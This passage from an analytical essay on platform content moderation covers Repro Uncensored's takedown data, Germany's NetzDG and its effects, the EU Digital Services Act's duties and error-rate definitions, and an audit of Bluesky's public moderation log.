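Critics of the change often cite figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship of movements for gender, health and justice. Arab 48 and other outlets report that it counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae corrects the second figure, reporting that the group recorded 657 incidents on all platforms, in 44 countries, and that 514 of them were on Meta's. The monthly average for Meta therefore rose nearly fivefold, from about 18 to about 86. The uncorrected figure would put the increase at more than sixfold.

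The two totals may not cover the same things. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 210 incidents were account removals and severe restrictions affecting groups such as abortion providers and queer organisations, compared with 81 in 2024. The group seems to have published the total of 210 before the end of 2025, during a wave of takedowns that began in October and affected more than 50 organisations. Its current list also includes civil-rights cases and other subjects. Meta denied that there was an escalating trend of censorship.

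Repro Uncensored relies on people to report cases through an online form and does not claim that its list is complete. As more people hear of the form, reports can rise faster than takedowns. If affected users were three times as likely to report a case in 2026 as in 2025, the nearly fivefold increase in reports would correspond to a rise in takedowns of only about 60%. People who never hear of the form can't report through it, so the true number of takedowns could be much higher than 514.

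Many incidents may have been unrelated to language models. Instagram removed or restricted accounts that supported Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, shortly before the presidential runoff. Meta said that most of its account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. A human reviewer would have had to carry out the same orders. Since late August 2026, the group has also recorded about 100 cases in which coordinated copyright complaints targeted Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations. The complaints may have been false even if the platform's software processed them as intended.

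The group's data on appeals are more relevant to oversight. Users reported appealing in 296 cases, but according to Infobae, only 98 of these have a documented reply. It is unknown whether a person wrote any of the replies. Users who got a quick, satisfactory answer had less reason to contact the group, so the overall share of unanswered appeals is probably lower than two-thirds.

### Separating the model from the cuts

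A rise in wrongful bans after the change would not show whether the models or the loss of staff had caused it. Suppose Meta counted how many of every 1,000 bans were wrong and still uncorrected after a month, and found these results:

| | Full review teams | Reduced teams |
|---|---|---|
| Older software | 20 | 40 |
| Language models | 15 | 35 |

In this example, replacing older software with language models prevents five lasting mistakes, and reducing the review teams adds 20. Users who experienced only the combined change would see lasting mistakes rise from 20 to 35, and might reasonably blame AI. With different numbers, the models could be responsible for the whole increase.

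Meta could probably fill in such a table with real data, because it is replacing reviewers faster for some kinds of content than for others and knows when each team shrank. It would need to randomly sample bans from before and after each change and have people judge them without knowing who or what made the decision. If errors rose when the model changed but the team did not, the model would be the likely cause. If initial decisions stayed as accurate but wrongful bans lasted longer, the loss of oversight would be the better explanation.

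Outsiders can't do this work, because the banned user's posts usually disappear with the account. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases. The centre therefore could not independently judge whether those bans were right. Platforms could keep the disputed posts and share them securely with a reviewer, although the law may limit who can receive child sexual abuse material.

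An auditor could test whether cost drove the deployment by comparing Meta's decisions with its own stated standard. Meta promises in its Transparency Center to use AI-first enforcement only where the technology consistently outperforms current methods in every test. If Meta replaced reviewers in a language where its models had not yet met that standard, savings would be a more convincing explanation than quality. Meta has not published the dates of each test and deployment, which would largely settle the question.

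Evidence that Meta wanted to save money already comes from the Financial Times' sources and from a Reuters report, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, on an internal planning document. Under that plan, Meta could have cut many teams by 60%, on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. The plan concerned the whole company, not moderation in particular. Proof of the motive would not show that the models make more mistakes than the reviewers did, because a cheaper system can also be more accurate. Such proof would matter most for specialists in difficult cases and smaller languages, where Meta's savings are probably modest and average test results are least informative.

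## Removal deadlines and the EU's Digital Services Act

Meta could decide how quickly to replace its reviewers and which test results to publish, but laws can limit that freedom. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened platforms with fines for leaving illegal content up. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, mostly requires them to explain their decisions, hear complaints and publish data. The two laws should affect errors differently, because NetzDG's fines and deadlines change what a platform aims for, while the DSA's duties mainly strengthen oversight.

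### Fines for leaving illegal content up

More than a million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and hate speech against them spread on social media. Platforms promised to remove most illegal content within 24 hours of a report. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) describes how the justice minister, Heiko Maas, had a youth-protection organisation test that promise with about 200 posts per platform. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Maas used the test to justify a law, though opponents questioned its methods.

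NetzDG covered commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a network had to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours and usually had seven days to decide on less obvious cases. Fines could reach €50 million. The law relied on about 20 existing speech offences, including incitement to hatred and defamation, and created no new ones.

Critics expected the law to cause over-removal. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, pointed out that platforms risked huge fines for removing too little but faced no legal consequences for removing more than necessary. Under the rule from the first section, if the expected fine made a missed violation four times as bad as a wrongful removal, a platform that had considered both errors equally bad would lower its removal threshold from 50% to 20%.

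The deadlines could cause further mistakes. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) explains that moderators need context and knowledge of criminal law to recognise offences such as libel. Tight deadlines make this review more expensive, so a platform trying to limit costs will send fewer doubtful posts to its lawyers. If only missed violations can lead to a fine, the platform will probably remove many of the others without legal review.

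Other features of German law weakened these incentives. The authorities could fine a platform only for systematic failures, not for an honest mistake about one post. Users could also sue over removals. In August 2018, a court in Munich ruled that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, while one in Dresden ruled that it could delete hate speech even if the post broke no law. In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice let Facebook ban some legal speech but required the company to tell users what it had removed and why, and to give them a chance to respond.

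### Complaints and removals in 2018

On the day the fines took effect, 1 January 2018, Twitter and Facebook took down a far-right politician's post about "Muslim hordes". Twitter then suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking the post. Echikson and Knodt found no further press reports of doubtful removals in the next six months, and the platforms' reports for that period contained little evidence of the wave of over-removal that critics thought had begun.

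| Platform | Items reported under NetzDG | Items removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 332 | 26.4% |

(The YouTube total comes from Heldt, because the 241,827 that Echikson and Knodt give does not match their own removal rate.)

Platforms that rejected at least seven in ten complaints were evidently not deleting everything users reported, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' prediction. But nobody knows how many of the reported items were illegal, so the rejection rates don't show that the removals were correct. If only 5% of the items reported to Twitter were illegal, more than half of its removals were mistakes.

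High removal rates are just as ambiguous. In an EU monitoring exercise before the fines took effect, two accredited German organisations reported a little over 200 items to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which removed all of them. The organisations may have reported only clear violations, or the platforms may have stopped checking the reports.

The larger gap in the data arises because all three platforms checked a reported post against their own worldwide standards first, and considered German law only if the post passed. Facebook blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred in the first half of 2018, but removed about six million pieces of hate speech worldwide under its own rules. If NetzDG made moderators stricter in applying those rules, the extra removals would be counted in the worldwide figure. Heldt also warns that a platform might broaden its rules to cover several countries'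 definitions of hate speech, and so remove posts that are legal where their authors live.

Facebook received so few complaints partly because it made the NetzDG form hard to find. Users had to leave the post they wanted to report and follow a link beside the company's legal information. The form then warned them that false statements could be punishable. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

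eco, a German internet-industry association, opposed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) as a threat to free expression, but its statement *Interim Reports Show That The Network Enforcement Act Is And Will Remain* (2018) said the law had not significantly changed deletion rates. eco attributed the growth in removals to better technology and greater awareness of the problem. A later review for the justice ministry, *Evaluation des NetzDG* (Eifert, 2020), concluded that the law had significantly improved complaint handling and the platforms' public accountability.

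### Deleted comments and hateful tweets

Two later studies used data other than the platforms' own reports. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) tracked nearly 1.3 million comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Over two weeks in summer 2023, 43,497 of them disappeared. Legal experts judged whether the deleted comments broke national law. The last column below is the product of the other two.

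| | Share of comments deleted | Legal share of deleted comments | Legal comments deleted, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.58% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.10% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.44% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

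The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that advocates free expression, suggests that NetzDG could explain why such a high share of the comments deleted in Germany were legal. But this share also rises when users post fewer illegal comments. The last column better measures the risk that a legal comment will disappear. On YouTube, legal comments disappeared most often in Germany, but on Facebook they disappeared only about half as often in Germany as in France, where the Constitutional Council had struck down similar removal deadlines in 2020.

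The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Many legal comments break a platform's rules, and some are spam. More worryingly, over 56% of the deleted comments, on average, were ordinary expressions of opinion without attacks or hate speech. But without comparable data from before 2018, the study can't show that NetzDG caused those deletions.

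Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, did compare periods before and after the law. They collected tweets containing the word "refugee" and scored them with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier described earlier. Among users who had been the most toxic before the law, average toxicity fell by 19% relative to less toxic users. They also estimate that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year in Germany. Attacks on refugees fell twice as much when they involved several perpetrators, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the law made it harder to coordinate attacks online. Attitudes towards refugees did not improve.

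This is good evidence that the law changed what people read and wrote, but it does not measure how accurate the removals were. The study used only tweets that were still online, so the average would also have fallen if Twitter had wrongly removed angry but legal tweets. The researchers found no sign that users talked more about censorship, though people who expected removal might have kept quiet. A later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025), acknowledges that removing posts may distort online speech and suggests that language models could soften hateful wording instead.

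### What the Digital Services Act requires

In May 2024, Germany replaced most of NetzDG with a law that implements the DSA. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removals. Article 16 requires platforms to decide on reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. Article 14 requires them to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their own rules, which account for most removals.

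| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation tools |
| 17 | Give affected users a statement of reasons, including the rule and any use of automation |
| 20 | Offer free internal appeals for at least six months |
| 21 | Engage with certified out-of-court dispute bodies |
| 24 | Send statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission |
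| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
| 42 | Report every six months, with accuracy broken down by official language |

The duties in Articles 34, 35, 37 and 42 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks these services must assess include discrimination and harm to freedom of expression. A classifier that removed too many posts by one ethnic group could therefore be a systemic risk, even if each removal looked like a small mistake.

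Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals, which a platform may not make solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up. The Oversight Board recommends similar explanations and human review in its principles for account bans, described in the previous section, but it can't impose fines.

A user who loses an internal appeal can take the dispute to an out-of-court body. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its annual revenue for failing to hear appeals as well as for failing to act on reports. The DSA can therefore make both wrongful removals and missed violations more expensive for platforms, whereas NetzDG did so only for missed violations.

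### Error rates, statements and appeals

Platforms' early reports under the DSA were hard to compare, so the Commission introduced common templates, which companies began using in early 2026. The figures in these reports may still measure different things, since the DSA itself doesn't define an error rate.

Suppose software checks 50 million posts and removes 100,000, of which 8,000 broke no rule. Users appeal 3,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 1,200 of them.

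| Possible definition | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, as a share of removals | 8% |
| Reversals, as a share of removals | 1.2% |
| Reversals, as a share of appeals | 40% |
| Wrongful removals, as a share of posts checked | 0.016% |

All four figures describe the same system. Only the first and last require the platform to find mistakes that nobody appealed, for instance by having people check a random sample. A platform that published the second figure could halve its reported error rate by making the appeal process harder to find.

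The breakdown by language in Article 42 is more promising, but it covers only the official languages of EU member states. Arabic is not one of them, so a platform can comply without publishing the figures that would reveal the Arabic errors described earlier. Platforms can also report a single figure for all dialects of a language such as English.

The Commission's database of statements of reasons contains billions of moderation decisions, but researchers have found it hard to use. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined the 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They found that many were inconsistent, especially those from X, and that some of the platforms' practices did not fit the database's categories. Shahi and colleagues (2025) then analysed 1.58 billion decisions from the eight months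 around the 2024 European elections. They found no significant change in enforcement around the vote, but could not tell whether the platforms had kept enforcement the same or the database was too crude to show a change.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common reason in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and services", which doesn't reveal the subject of the rule. A more basic problem is that the database doesn't contain the posts, so outsiders can count removals but can't judge whether they were right.

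Out-of-court bodies examine individual posts when platforms supply them. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Like YouTube's reversal rate in 2020, this figure is not an error rate. It also includes some cases that users won by default. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, rules for the user if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content.

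In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content, and that their appeals did not appear to let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Meta disagreed. The finding about appeals seems to conflict with the Oversight Board's report, mentioned earlier, that most users who appealed against hate speech removals added an explanation. The Board may count choosing a preset reason, such as "I was joking", as an explanation, while the Commission may not. Either way, a human reviewer who doesn't have the user's account of the post has little more information than the classifier had.

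### Individual cases and mass administration

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek argues that regulators pay too much attention to individual posts. Platforms make so many decisions that moderation resembles a government agency handling millions of claims more than a court hearing cases. In her view, the most important choices come before any dispute, when a company designs its software, sets thresholds and decides which errors it prefers. Giving users more rights of appeal does not change those choices and can produce what she calls "accountability theater". Douek proposes regulating the system through measures such as annual moderation plans, audits, and separating staff who enforce the rules from those with other business interests.

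In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 reply to Douek in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, Kate Klonick agrees that moderation is a complex system but denies that scholars had overlooked this. She objects that Douek bases her "standard picture" of the field on eight works and simplifies their arguments. One of the eight is Klonick's *The New Governors*, so she is also defending her own work.

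Her more important objection is that a system includes its individual decisions, so understanding the system requires accurate knowledge of those decisions. A reform that treats individual rights as outdated could also weaken protections that advocates spent years winning. She also worries about Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation, because it would give the state more influence over online speech.

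The case of the Colombian police cartoon supports part of each argument. Successful appeals did not stop the software from removing new copies, but they were the best available evidence that the cartoon did not belong in the image bank. A regulator that replaced appeals with yearly audits would have lost that evidence.

Articles 17, 20 and 21 of the DSA give individual users reasons and appeals, while Articles 34, 35 and 37 require large platforms to assess their moderation as a system and have it audited. The two sets of rules are only weakly connected. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision promptly, but doesn't expressly require it to find other posts affected by the same fault or correct the software that caused it. A large platform might have to do this under Article 35 if the errors amounted to a systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice that hundreds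 of separate appeals had the same cause.

### Bluesky's public log

Bluesky's public log gives the address of each labelled post, so outsiders can examine errors that they cannot see in the EU database. Singh and colleagues used this log to audit the network's default moderation service, which applied 18.3 million labels in 2025. They retrieved the posts for about 10.7 million of those labels.

In the study, the median delay between a post's publication and its labelling was 5.5 seconds for pornography, 8.4 days for rudeness and 10.8 days for threats. This fits the division of work between software and human moderators described earlier. The delay includes any time before someone reported the post.

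To measure precision, the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Agreement ranged from 100% for pornography to 51% for rudeness. The sample gave rare and common labels equal weight. Weighting each result by how often Bluesky used the label gives a precision of about 95% for the whole service, because pornography accounts for most labels. This average barely reflects the low agreement on rudeness. The test itself may partly explain that low agreement, because 97% of the sampled posts labelled rude were replies, and the researchers read them without the rest of the conversation.

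Recall was much lower. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. In the comparison of language models described earlier, an overlapping team found recall of 12% in another sample. Software applied all six labels, catching 6 of the 10 harmful posts in the categories it covers. Moderators had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts outside those categories.

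The researchers also used the public log to look for causes. Hive's classifier scores each image in about a hundred visual categories, and Bluesky then converts some of the scores into labels using fixed rules, a version of which it has published. When the researchers ran 336 labelled images through the published version, it reproduced 93% of the decisions to label. They then examined 336 similar images that Bluesky had not labelled and found 36 that two annotators considered unsafe but that both Bluesky and the published rules had missed.

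In 22 of the 36 cases, a relevant score fell short of a threshold, which in some categories was 0.98. Lower thresholds would have caught some of these images but caused more mistakes elsewhere. In the other 14, Hive gave high scores in categories that Bluesky's rules did not use, such as "general suggestive". A better classifier would not have helped in those cases, because the existing one had already recognised what the images showed. Any fault lay in how Bluesky connected the classifier to its labels. Bluesky may have left those categories out on purpose, to avoid labelling every image of a shirtless man.

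The log can also show repeated false positives. One group of posts labelled as self-harm contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, shared to protest against the erasure of slavery from history. In a table of totals, these errors would have been indistinguishable from correct self-harm labels.

The researchers could not retrieve about a third of the labelled Bluesky posts, often because someone had deleted them. The missing posts may have included the worst violations. Publishing every decision on a larger network could expose private users or help people find abusive material. A regulator could get many of the benefits of Bluesky's openness by giving approved researchers a random sample of decisions, including the posts.

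### Evidence that errors have fallen

Under the DSA, platforms have corrected many individual mistakes after users won appeals they might otherwise have been unable to make. There is no comparable evidence yet that the law has made any systematic error rarer. Showing that would require an error rate for a particular language, group or topic, measured the same way before and after the law. The NetzDG research includes a before-and-after comparison, but it measures toxicity, and platforms began publishing DSA error rates only once the DSA applied to them.

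Scam ads fell after Taiwan made platforms verify their advertisers, which suggests that law can reduce a systematic error. But that duty was unusually easy to check. An official can establish whether an advertiser has proved its identity more easily than whether a classifier treats two dialects equally.

The DSA could have a similar effect if visible errors led to fines, lawsuits or embarrassment. For that, platforms would have to publish figures that outsiders can interpret. A platform that reports one error rate for all German posts has little reason to fix a fault that affects only people who write about the Holocaust, because fixing it would barely change the reported rate.

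Researchers could test the DSA's effect by comparing posts in the same language inside and outside the EU. Portuguese would suit this test because a platform probably uses similar software in Portugal and Brazil, but the DSA protects users only in Portugal. If wrongful removals fell faster in Portugal than in Brazil after 2023, and no other change in either country explained the difference, the law would be a likely cause. The comparison would miss any improvement that a platform made worldwide in response to the DSA, and it would have to account for differences between the two varieties of Portuguese. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under Article 40 to study systemic risks in the EU, but they would still need the company's cooperation to get the Brazilian data.
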